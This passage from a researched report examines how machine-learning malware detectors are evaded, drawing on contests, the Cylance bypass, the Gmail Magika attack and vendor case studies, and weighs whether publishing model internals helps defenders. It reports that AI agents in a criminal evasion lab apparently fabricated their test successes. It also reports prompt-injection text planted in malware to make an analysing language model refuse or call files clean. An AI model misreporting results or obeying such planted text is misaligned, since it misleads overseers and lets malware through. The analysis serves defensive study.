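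Fifty files are also a small and selective sample. In 2020, the organisers chose malware that all three models detected and that behaved recognisably in the sandbox. SECRET identified 30 malware families among the files, so most families had only one or two examples. The contestants altered compiled programs, but Elastic points out that real attackers more often change the source code or how they compile it. The results are therefore limited evidence about attackers who write their own malware.

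False positives are a more serious problem for judging the defences. Every accepted detector had met the 1% limit on the organisers' hidden files, yet SECRET found that the 2020 models flagged most of the clean files it took from the Windows system folder. Kaspersky found the same problem when it tested the 2021 models on ordinary applications and Windows components. SECRET's winning detector flagged most of the clean files in that test. Kaspersky suspects that the contestants and the organisers both used EMBER data, and that the detectors therefore learned to recognise only the kind of clean files in the hidden test.

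A detector that treats most unfamiliar software as malicious is hard to evade, so some of the robustness in the 2020 and 2021 results may come from false alarms that the organisers' test missed. Neither team gives exact figures for its informal checks, so the amount is unknown. SECRET suggested measuring false positives at every stage, and Kaspersky asked for more clean files in the hidden test.

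### Competitions with a fixed attack

*The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) reports on another contest with different rules. Nine teams took part, and attackers and defenders did not know each other's methods. TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge* reports that the university's team won both tracks and that its defence was the most robust against files from the organisers and from all its competitors.

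In the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, held in 2025 as part of the European research project ELSA, contestants tested their own detectors using data and evaluation code supplied by the organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues. No teams competed as attackers. The training set has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the robustness tests use 5,000 clean and 1,250 malicious apps from the following years.

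In the first track, the attacker alters Drebin's features directly. The attacker knows the features, sees the detector's scores and can make unlimited queries. In the second, the attacker alters real apps without knowing the detector or its features. Both tracks limit false positives to 1%. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) published the results in *DeepTrust*, which also describes their own detector, the winner of the first track.

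| Detector | Clean apps flagged | Malware detected, unaltered | Detected after 25 feature changes | Detected after 100 feature changes | Detected after attack on real apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
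| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

DeepTrust detected more than three times as much malware as Sec-SVM after 100 feature changes, but it still missed four-fifths of it. The attack on real apps in the second track barely affected DeepTrust, but this result is unofficial because the team had not entered that track. C-PCT, a neural network designed for regular updates, had the track's best official result, although it detected almost no malware after 100 feature changes. A detector's rank against one kind of attack was therefore a poor predictor of its rank against the other.

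Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute DeepTrust's robustness to checking an app with differently trained neural networks in sequence. DeepTrust flags the app if the first network estimates the probability of malware at 78% or more, or if the second estimates it at 50% or more. Otherwise, an anomaly check determines whether DeepTrust passes the app or applies a lower threshold of 50% to the first network's estimate. In the simpler versions used to test the idea, the three steps amount to flagging an app whenever either network's estimate is at least 50%. PEberus combined its components on the same principle.

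This principle makes evasion harder but uses up more of the allowed false positives. In one of the team's comparisons, a single network detected 16.4% of malware after 25 feature changes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean apps. Combining it with a second network in sequence raised these figures to 22.2% and 0.9%, while averaging the two networks' outputs lowered them to 14.7% and 0.4%. Averaging might have detected more malware if its threshold had been lowered to match the sequence's false positive rate.

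DeepTrust's final design wrongly flagged 49 of the 5,000 clean test apps, one fewer than the limit, while Sec-SVM flagged 22. The first network alone detected 47.0% of malware after 25 changes, more than DeepTrust did, but it would have been disqualified because it flagged 1.7% of clean apps.

DeepTrust's developers also chose its training settings by how well their networks withstood feature attacks of up to 25, 50 and 100 changes, the same budgets the competition used. The contest therefore did not test DeepTrust against an attacker who had studied its design. Its hidden steps could confuse an attacker who sees only the final score, but an attacker who knew all the networks could attack them together, as Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did with other two-model defences.

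The third track had no attacks and measured ageing by average F1 over four later periods. The ordinary Drebin detector came first with 0.793, although it had detected nothing after 100 feature changes. DeepTrust came second with 0.782, and C-PCT came last with 0.616.

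## Evidence from deployed products and real attackers

Nobody relied on the competition detectors to protect real computers. Whether the same weaknesses matter in practice depends on how commercial products respond to altered files and on what criminals do. Evidence on both is much scarcer than laboratory results, because companies keep their models secret and vendors can't count the attacks their products miss.

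### The Cylance bypass of 2019

CylancePROTECT is a commercial security product that uses a neural network to classify programs. On 18 July 2019, two researchers from the security company Skylight Cyber announced that adding benign content to malware could make the product classify most of it as clean. According to their summary in the AI Incident Database, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a set of 384 malicious files. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity, for its article *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the whole project, including the write-up, took about a week. They did not warn Cylance before the announcement because they did not consider the problem a software vulnerability.

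BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem but denied that the bypass was universal, saying that it affected one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. By 21 July, three days after the disclosure, the company had corrected the scoring on its own servers, and it promised an update for customers' computers within days. It added tampering checks to the feature extraction, changed the model so that certain features could no longer outweigh the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

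The CERT Coordination Center publishes warnings about software flaws. Its 1 August notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), lists the researchers' reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. The researchers tested 384 files, so chance would move their result by only three or four percentage points either way. The gap therefore probably comes from different test files or a different definition of success, unless Cylance tested very few files. Even the lower rate is bad for a defender, because an attacker would need only two attempts on average.

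The CERT Coordination Center's notice says that the patch should stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find, but that the remaining features almost certainly leave attackers enough freedom to evade detection. CERT inferred this mainly from attacks on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such attacks harder. Researchers had already evaded MalConv in 2018 by making small changes to real files.

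The Cylance case shows that a commercial model can have the same weakness as the spam filters that Lowd and Meek studied: benign content can outweigh malicious content. It doesn't show how many customers were at risk. The tests concerned the file classifier, but the product also included memory protection and script control. The notice reports no criminal use of the bypass.

### Altered files and commercial engines

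Most researchers alter malware to fool an open model and then scan it with commercial antivirus engines to see whether the attack transfers. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) tested 200 files altered by the GAMMA attack against the roughly 70 engines on VirusTotal. On average, about 47 engines detected each original file and 35 detected the altered version, a drop of about a quarter. In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), the same attack reduced the detections of one Petya ransomware file from 59 to 40.

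Android engines have similar problems. *Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) tested 60 engines with apps altered in two ways. Ten engines withstood the simpler attack, and five withstood the stronger one. The other engines' losses ranged from a small to a large share of their detections.

A drop in detections also doesn't prove that an attack exploited machine learning. Košťál and Jureček recount an early test in which the median number of engines detecting a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after Gym-Malware's trained agent altered it, and to 16 after random changes. Training against an open model therefore gave the agent no advantage in this test. CUJO AI's small comparison after the 2020 competition suggested the same.

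More recent tests use installed products. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced the attack MalGuise, tested 1,000 altered files on five commercial products running on a separate machine. *PhantomCall* (2026) compared MalGuise with a newer attack, using 5,029 files for each. The engines were newly installed on 24 April 2026, with default settings and current signatures. The newer attack got 14% to 18% of its files past each of three commercial engines, and MalGuise got 15% to 16%.

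*PhantomCall* attributes these modest rates to evidence that the attacks leave unchanged, such as a program's imports and text. *Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that commercial products combine several kinds of detection but still rely largely on fixed patterns in files, so an attack can fool a substitute model without changing the evidence the product uses.

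A rate of 15% is still useful to a criminal with many files to choose from. If each of ten altered files had an independent 15% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 80%. The true chance is probably lower, because a product that recognises one altered file may also recognise others made in the same way.

*PhantomCall* also calls limited transfer a fundamental property of this class of attack, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two attacks and three commercial engines. Košťál and Jureček cite much higher evasion rates for another attack, MalwareTotal. Its developers reported evading two commercial products with 92.6% and 98.5% of files, compared with 17.3% and 14.9% for GAMMA. They did not name the products, so the figures are hard to check. If the figures are right, a product that resists one published attack may offer little protection against another.

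### Why online scans differ from installed products

VirusTotal's results are convenient for researchers, but the service warns against using them to compare antivirus products. Its page *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* explains that its engines are command-line versions, which may lack the behavioural analysis and firewalls of the desktop products. An installed product can therefore stop a malicious program that its VirusTotal version missed.

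An engine on VirusTotal may also flag an altered file that the customer's version misses. According to VirusTotal, vendors often configure their engines specially for the service, with more aggressive rules or signatures that are still being tested. VirusTotal results can therefore overestimate or underestimate what customers' versions detect.

An average over 70 engines also gives a little-used product as much weight as a leading one. Košťál and Jureček found that most of ten leading products resisted their altered files, while some other engines on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable. The average therefore overstates the risk to a company that uses one of the leading products.

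When an engine misses malware, VirusTotal forwards the file to the engine's vendor, which can then add a signature. The first scan therefore measures how well an engine detects a new altered file, but not how long that file remains useful to an attacker.

Fresh installations avoid the special configuration, but the engines in *PhantomCall* classified the files by static analysis, so protection that monitors running programs could not intervene. The share of files that could have completed an attack on a fully protected computer may therefore be lower than 14% to 18%.

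### A gradient attack on Gmail

Researchers can measure a deployed system more directly when they have its exact model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a neural network that identifies file types but does not judge whether files are malicious. Gmail used it to help choose which specialised malware scanner would examine an attachment. If Magika gets the type wrong, the attachment may go to a scanner poorly suited to it.

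Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used at the time, so Nasr and colleagues could compute its gradients. By changing 13 bytes or fewer per file, they made Magika misidentify 90% of the files across seven common formats while keeping the files valid. With Gmail's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail's whole system to a second account they owned.

The 90% applies to Magika alone and isn't the share of malware that would get through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the attack with a single PDF, and they chose one that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to make other changes to get past Gmail's fixed rules, and those changes could make a recipient less likely to open the file. Google engineers deployed a defence before the paper appeared, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works against the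 production system.

### Whether criminals need gradients

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients to cause harm. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, offer an economic explanation: criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and simple tricks often work. The group includes Anderson, who helped create EMBER, and Pierazzi, who helped define the constraints on real-file attacks. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) or by gradient calculations. The database includes the Cylance bypass, but researchers carried it out.

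Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 web pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found decades-old evasion tricks.

This evidence leaves out very successful attacks, because the 9,000 pages included only those the detector classified with low confidence. If an attack made the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, the experts never saw the page. Herzog and colleagues simulated attackers who used this strategy against Android detectors.

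In a second case, Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The first layers try to block large-scale attacks, including repeated queries, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker may never learn whether a particular change helped. Most laboratory attacks, in contrast, receive an answer to every query.

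Their third case is the phishing track of the 2021 evasion competition. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an automated attack. Query counts therefore don't measure the attacker's time, which is a large part of the effort an attack takes.

Researchers rarely measure that cost. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none included human labour.

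None of the three cases concerns malware files, so they support the argument about malware only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since malware authors also have easy options such as packing, which requires no knowledge of the detector's model. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. A defender who finds an altered file usually can't tell how the attacker chose the changes.

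The economic argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because it gives defenders a reason to worry less about gradient attacks but not about evasion in general. The Cylance bypass took little effort, and the CERT Coordination Center thought unsophisticated attackers could use it. Gradient attacks can also be the easiest option against some systems. Nasr and colleagues argue that misleading Magika was easier than hiding malware from the specialised scanners behind it.

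Apruzzese and colleagues also conclude that a defence is worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

### An evasion laboratory run with AI agents

In June 2026, Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* described a laboratory that criminals had set up to test malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. EDR products monitor activity on a computer and help analysts respond to attacks. Sophos discovered the laboratory when an unfamiliar computer, registered under a customer's account, triggered alerts about malicious files in a test folder.

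The criminals used several AI agents. One, based on Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others, which tested files, wrote documentation and maintained the system. The agents had instructions to read articles on a security company's blog, extract attack techniques and try to reproduce them in the laboratory. Sophos also found signs that the criminals had taken ideas from other companies' published research, which is relevant to what researchers should publish.

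Sophos describes a structured cycle of development and testing in which people oversaw the agents, reviewed the results and decided what to change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* adds that the malware itself contained no AI. The work produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques.

It is unclear how well these modules worked. The agents first reported a high failure rate and then, after repeated revisions, almost universal success. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support the later claim. Its director of threat intelligence, Rafe Pilling, told Help Net Security (*Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*) that the agents had probably made up some of the results, though Sophos lacked the data to explain the whole discrepancy.

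Sophos linked the laboratory to an active ransomware group, which it did not name because of continuing investigations. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) adds that the same operator later used the laboratory's output to deploy ransomware and steal data, and that the agents reduced weeks of manual work to days. The later attacks show that the criminals found the output useful, but not that it evaded any of the three products, since a victim may have had a different product or none.

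The Sophos case fits the economic argument fairly well. The criminals tested whole products by trial and error, much as a black-box attacker does in the laboratory, and used agents to reduce the work. Sophos reports no attempt to calculate gradients or copy a vendor's model. Reducing the work could also make more demanding attacks worthwhile, but this case includes no example of one.

### Text aimed at AI analysis

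ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in August 2026, describes a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script included a request for help with building a nuclear weapon, which had no effect on what the script did. ESET believes the attackers wanted a language model inspecting the script to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

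In June, before ESET's report, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) described spyware containing text about nuclear and biological weapons. ESET also mentions malicious software packages with planted text that either contained instructions for the model to report the file as clean or filled so much of the model's input that the malicious code might escape analysis.

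These attacks resemble evasion of a malware classifier because they add content that affects only the model's judgement. They also support Apruzzese and colleagues' view of criminals, since writing a sentence takes far less effort than calculating gradients. But a language model that helps an analyst read a script is a different system from a classifier trained on malware features, so planted text that stops the language model may have no effect on the classifier.

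ESET describes an attempt but gives no evidence that it fooled a scanner. The danger depends partly on how the system handles a refusal from the language model. The attack succeeds if the system treats a refusal as a clean result, but if a refusal sends the file to another detector or a person, the planted text may draw attention to it. ESET recommends such further checks. Its vice president for AI, Juraj Janosik, told Help Net Security that some non-AI layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex models (*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*).

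### Why successful evasions are hard to count

Few cases are known, but defenders are more likely to see attacks that fail than ones that succeed. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks, of which 50 use files tailored to fool a detector's model. If 90% of the tailored files and 10% of the others get through, the vendor detects 5 tailored files and 855 others. Tailored files make up 5% of the attacks but about 0.6% of what the vendor detects. Investigators may find some of the missed files after a theft or a ransom demand, but they may not be able to tell why the detector failed.

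Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers twelve months of cases from the company's managed detection and response service, in which its analysts monitor customers' systems. Sophos had tagged 86 cases for AI involvement up to late June 2026, and a review confirmed 34 of them as hostile uses of AI. Analysts' investigations found four more that the tags had missed, including the evasion laboratory, which is the most relevant case here.

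It is also hard to tell whether AI helped make a piece of malware. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security says that in her current job she has not knowingly analysed malware written entirely by AI. Scripts sometimes contain telltale comments, but compiling a program removes them. She adds that it isn't easy to tell whether a person or an AI system devised a custom method of disguising code.

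Vendors decide which cases to publish and how much to reveal. Sophos and ESET sell the layered protection that their reports recommend, and a vendor has little reason to publicise an attack that defeated its product. Sophos did disclose that criminals had tested malware against its software, but customers can't check its assessment without the test output. In the Cylance case, outside researchers published a success rate well above the vendor's.

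## Whether publishing model internals helps defenders more than attackers

A malware classifier's internals are its training data, feature code, architecture, weights and thresholds. If vendors published these, customers could check the vendors' claims, but criminals could study the same material. Vendors keep most of their internals secret, while researchers usually publish theirs, often with code for attacking the classifiers.

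### Help for attackers and help for defenders

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) starts from two contradictory slogans: "there is no security through obscurity," from computer security experts, and "loose lips sink ships," from the military. Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers by revealing something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders by showing them how to fix a weakness or by alerting more of them to it. Combining the two answers gives four cases.

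| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publishing is better in the open-source case, and secrecy is better in the military case. The information-sharing case is harder to judge because the same facts help both attackers and defenders a lot.

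Five kinds of material matter for malware classifiers, and each offers something to both sides.

| What someone publishes | What attackers can do with it | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Features and labels of known files | Train a substitute model | Compare detectors on the same files |
| Feature code | See how a change to a file alters the model's input | Look for features that are easy to manipulate |
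| A research model's weights | Practise on a model that protects nobody, then hope for transfer | Test defences with white-box attacks |
| A deployed model's weights | Test files in private against a model that protects real computers | Check the vendor's claims |
| Attack code | Alter files without developing a method | Repeat an attack on a new defence |

Publishing features and labels is closest to Swire's open-source case. Publishing a deployed model's weights is closest to his military case, because the company that has to repair the model already has them. Research weights and attack code fall in between, and where they fall depends largely on how well attacks on open models transfer to products.

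### Kerckhoffs's principle and a model without a key

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security experts often extend this principle to computer systems. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, Schneier (2004) argues that secrecy usually provides only a false sense of security. He was writing about the US Department of Homeland Security, which wanted regulators to keep reports of network outages secret in case cyberterrorists used them to choose targets. The same argument applies to a vendor that hopes nobody will discover its model's weaknesses, because it has less reason to remove them.

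However, a classifier has no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key. Someone whose key leaks can choose a new one and keep the same cipher, but a company whose model weights leak has to retrain the model, and a new model trained on similar data may have similar weaknesses.

Signatures are more like a key because analysts can replace them quickly. In the three-layer detector that Ponte and colleagues built, signatures stopped far fewer attacks once the attacker knew them. This result is a good reason to keep current signatures secret, but it isn't evidence that hiding the feature code or architecture would help.

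### How much secrecy survives repeated attacks

Swire also explains why secrecy tends to protect computers less well than military bases. Many defensive tricks work best the first time. A hidden trap may stop one intruder, but an intruder who can easily come back a thousand times will learn where it is. Firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods all face repeated attacks that take little effort. In a mailing-list post from the same year, *Security & Obscurity*, Swire adds that attackers in computing communicate with one another, which makes openness the right choice more often than in physical settings.

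Anyone who can install a commercial malware detector can test files on it. Sophos discovered a laboratory where criminals did this with products from three companies. An attacker can also start by developing altered files on an open model, without using the commercial product.

Keeping model internals secret still has some value, because attacks developed against one model often fail against another, as Kaspersky's team found in the 2021 evasion competition. A vendor can also delay its verdicts or withhold scores so that attackers learn less from each attempt.

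A vendor may overestimate how much protection secrecy gives. Replying to Swire on Shostack + Friends Blog, the security specialist Adam Shostack points out that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack. A defender who underestimates this may assume attackers will need weeks to work something out when they need much less time.

### Whether outsiders find the faults

Publishing a model lets other people look for faults that its makers missed. Gibert and colleagues could trace the fault in the non-negative MalConv because the competition's organisers had released the model. Google deployed a defence for Magika, the file-type model used in Gmail, after Nasr and colleagues attacked its published weights. By contrast, nobody made a real comparison with the partly secret PE-Miner, although Anderson and Roth note that many papers cite it.

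Access doesn't guarantee that competent people will examine a system, though. Microsoft argued in an undated statement, *Security*, that open source code does not by itself lead to effective security review, and that a fair count would find about as many flaws in open programs as in commercial ones. Microsoft sold closed software and had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Swire also argues that the benefits of review depend on how expert the insiders and outsiders are, what incentives they have to improve the defence, whether the experts stay involved, and how patches reach users.

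EMBER's reference model meets most of these conditions, because hundreds of researchers use it and any of them can train a better one. Outsiders could also find faults in a company's published weights, but only the company could retrain and redistribute the model.

### Cheap attacks and slow repairs

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research reduces misuse. They argue that AI researchers took many of their ideas about openness from software security, where disclosure often favours defence, and cannot assume that the same holds for AI. Publication adds less danger if attackers would soon have made the discovery themselves, and it does more good if defenders have an adequate countermeasure. Defenders of ordinary software often have one, because a vendor can write a patch and send it to every customer, but some weaknesses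 in AI systems have no patch.

Releasing finished code or trained weights helps more people than publishing a general insight, which mainly helps those with the skill to build on it. Apruzzese and colleagues consider attackers with limited knowledge more common, so releasing attack code could increase the number of attackers more than publishing a paper would. AI agents may reduce this difference by turning descriptions into working code, as the agents in the criminals' laboratory tried to do.

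Criminals already have simple methods of evading detection, such as packing, and most published attack tools do much worse against leading products than against open models. Published attack code therefore makes a large difference only if it works against products and is easier to use than what criminals already have.

Repairing a classifier can be slow. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes employees of the security company CrowdStrike, says that labelling new data takes hours at best and that an expert may need weeks to analyse one program in detail. It also says that retraining a classifier on attacked examples can fundamentally change its decision boundary, so it may make mistakes on files it used to classify correctly. A vendor therefore has to test the new model on many clean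 and malicious files before sending it to customers. In the meantime, the vendor can add signatures for the published attack.

Some weaknesses cannot be fully fixed, so publishing them could give attackers a method without giving the vendor a patch. For example, a vendor can stop benign content from offsetting malicious content by making the model monotone, but this usually makes the model less accurate. Keeping this particular weakness secret would do little good, however, because researchers described it in spam filters in 2005 and any attacker can guess that a new product has it. A company that understands the problem can at least rely less on the model and more on other layers of defense.

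### How the time to fix changes the answer

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose researchers find a weakness in a deployed detector. If they publish it, attackers need 20 days to develop a working attack and the vendor needs 60 days to fix the weakness. Exposure, the time during which attackers can use the weakness, is

60 − 20 = 40 days

Now suppose the researchers keep it secret. If attackers find it themselves and use it unnoticed for 120 days before the vendor starts on a 60-day fix, exposure is

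120 + 60 = 180 days

If attackers never find it, exposure is zero.

The better choice therefore depends on p, the probability that attackers would find the weakness without help. Let F be the time to fix it, D the time attackers need after publication, and U the time their own discovery goes unnoticed. If F is greater than D, publishing gives less exposure on average when

p > (F − D) / (U + F)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 40 / 180, or about 22%. The next table varies only the time to fix.

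| Time to fix | Exposure if published | Exposure if secret and attackers find it | Publishing is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0 days | 130 days | 0% |
| 60 days | 40 days | 180 days | 22% |
| 180 days | 160 days | 300 days | 53% |
| 365 days | 345 days | 485 days | 71% |

In the last three rows, publishing shortens exposure by 140 days if attackers would have found the weakness anyway, regardless of how long the fix takes. If they would never have found it, publishing adds exposure, and the amount grows with the time to fix, from 40 days to 345. A slow fix therefore weakens the case for publishing, even though it lengthens exposure under both policies.

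If no fix is possible, secrecy can only delay exposure, but publishing never does better than secrecy in this model. But the model leaves out customers' own precautions. If customers can add another layer of protection within 60 days of learning about the weakness, the relevant time to fix is 60 days, even if the classifier never improves.

Publishing ready-made attack code could eliminate the 20 days attackers need to develop their own. Exposure would then rise from 40 days to 60 if the fix takes 60 days, and from 345 to 365 if it takes a year. Withholding the code matters most when the vendor can nearly finish the fix in those 20 days, and less when the fix takes a year, unless the code would also bring in many more attackers.

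The time needed to fix a malware classifier depends on whether the problem is a specific bypass or the underlying weakness. Cylance corrected its scoring within days of the 2019 disclosure, but the CERT Coordination Center expected similar bypasses to remain possible. Revealing the published trick therefore fits the top of the table fairly well, while the underlying weakness fits the bottom.

The probability p is even harder to estimate. Swire compares the problem to an efficient market, where prices already reflect all available information. If attackers already know about every flaw, publishing one gives them nothing new. Shostack thinks the case for openness does not require attackers to know every flaw, since it may be enough that they already know enough of the relevant facts. Such facts circulate in a public market, a restricted market for official but controlled sharing, and an underground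 market (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). The underground market matters most for estimating p, but defenders can see little of it.

### What publishers and vendors give as reasons

Anderson and Roth hoped that EMBER would stimulate malware research as public image collections had stimulated computer vision. They listed seven intended uses, including research on attacks against malware classifiers and defences against such attacks. The attack papers that followed were therefore an expected result of the release.

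Endgame, the company behind EMBER, sponsored the first evasion competition. In the announcement, now on Elastic's website, it said that it had long believed there was no security by obscurity and that sharing contestants' evasion strategies would be good for security. Defenders could learn from these strategies which changes leave malware working and prepare for some of them in advance.

Endgame also stressed that the three target models were not fit for production. They had comparatively little training data and no lists of known good or bad files. Endgame did not offer its commercial machine-learning detector, MalwareScore, as a target. Its example therefore supports publishing research models and attacks on them, but not publishing a product's weights.

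Microsoft wanted the 2020 contest to uncover countermeasures and to interest researchers who had worked only on image models. Both attackers and defenders had to publish their work to win. Companies and criminals could therefore use what they learned from the contest without having taken part.

Harang and Rudd released SOREL-20M because they considered EMBER too small. The disarmed malware in it probably gave criminals little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Joyce and colleagues count more than 41 million malware files on VirusShare, compared with 9.9 million in SOREL-20M.

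Vendors have two motives for secrecy. CrowdStrike has mentioned wanting to hide defenders' capabilities from attackers. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues add that the newest detection methods are part of a company's competitive advantage, so companies tend to share only older or partial detection logic through platforms such as VirusTotal. VirusTotal, by contrast, says that vendors often give it more aggressive settings than their customers get. Both practices may exist, since vendors differ and an engine can combine old methods with aggressive settings.

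Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. A company may gain from a trade secret even if publishing it would make customers safer, so vendors' secrecy about their models is weak evidence that it protects anyone. In a 2005 mailing-list post introducing the paper, Swire observed that supporters of open source also keep some things secret and that makers of closed software disclose more than people assume.

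Withholding detection logic also harms research. Most public datasets take their labels from antivirus products, so if those products use older or partial methods on VirusTotal, the labels are less accurate. Researchers then train and test their models on the same errors.

### How researchers used EMBER

Joyce and colleagues found that more than 600 publications from over 350 institutions had cited the first EMBER release. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to help sort a sample of these papers by topic.

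| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defence, such as malware classification | 36.2% |
| Surveys | 19.8% |
| Other benchmark datasets | 19.0% |
| Attack, such as evasion | 18.1% |
| Machine-learning architectures or algorithms | 6.9% |

Defensive papers were twice as common as offensive ones. Joyce and colleagues don't give the sample size, but the percentages fit 116 papers, with 42 on defence and 21 on attack. In a sample that small, chance could move the share of attack papers by about seven percentage points either way.

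The count shows that EMBER supported a lot of defensive research, some of which would have been difficult with the small or secret datasets that came before. But the ratio of two to one doesn't measure whether defenders gained more than attackers, because companies can use attack papers to find weaknesses and criminals can use defence papers to learn what to avoid. The papers also come mostly from academia, which produced 82% of those in a sample. The table leaves out criminals who use the dataset, since they don't write papers that cite it, and teachers who use it in courses from high school to graduate school.

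### Evidence from software vulnerabilities

Software security has better data on what happens after disclosure. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Ransbotham and Mitra (2015) compared attacks on flaws that discoverers made public immediately with attacks on flaws that discoverers first reported to the software's maker or security companies (limited disclosure). Their data included 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

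Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. The total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra write that attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but also ended sooner. They take the earlier end as a sign that full disclosure made companies deploy countermeasures faster, and they do not conclude that limited disclosure is better.

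The exposure example can produce the same pattern. If publication leads to nine attacks a day for 40 days, and secrecy leads to two a day for 180 days, the total is 360 in both cases. The harm can still differ, because attacks that arrive before companies have installed a fix are more likely to succeed.

Full disclosure had a larger effect when people reported many flaws, possibly because attackers targeted times when security staff were overworked. Ransbotham and Mitra also warn that weaker and poorer groups may bear more of the harm. A large company with its own analysts can react to a published bypass within hours, while a small one may have to wait for its vendor.

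Nizovtsev and Thursby use game theory to reach a similarly conditional answer in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*. In their model, users who want to minimise their own losses may choose to publish flaws, and this can benefit society as a whole only under certain parameter values.

These results are hard to apply to malware classifiers. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake that a patch removes, while a classifier may remain vulnerable to new versions of the same attack after every retraining. Attacks on software flaws are also easier to observe, because an intrusion detection system can raise an alert when someone exploits a known flaw, whereas a classifier raises no alert for a file that evades it. Even the software study may miss some early attacks, because intrusion detection systems often need a rule for a flaw before they can recognise attempts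 to exploit it.

Ransbotham and Mitra compared immediate disclosure with limited disclosure, in which a vendor learns about a flaw and can repair it. They did not study permanent secrecy, the approach most companies take with their models' weights. Their study is most relevant to a researcher who has found a bypass and must decide whom to tell first, and it gives little guidance on whether a company should publish its model.

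### Delayed, partial and vetted release

A researcher who finds a bypass can tell the vendor privately and publish after the fix. In the exposure example, this reduces exposure to zero if the vendor finishes its 60-day fix before attackers find the weakness. But a vendor without public pressure may take longer. If it takes 200 days and attackers find the weakness on day 50, exposure is 150 days, compared with 40 after immediate publication. Agreeing on a fixed publication date in advance keeps some of the pressure.

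Shevlane and Dafoe discuss two partial releases of language models. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, beginning with a small version, and the developers of Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news, gave researchers its weights on request. A security company could do something similar by publishing a detector after replacing it. The old detector would be less useful to attackers, particularly since vendors need recent training data to stop current threats. But if the new model learned many of the same patterns, files that fool the old one may also fool the new one.

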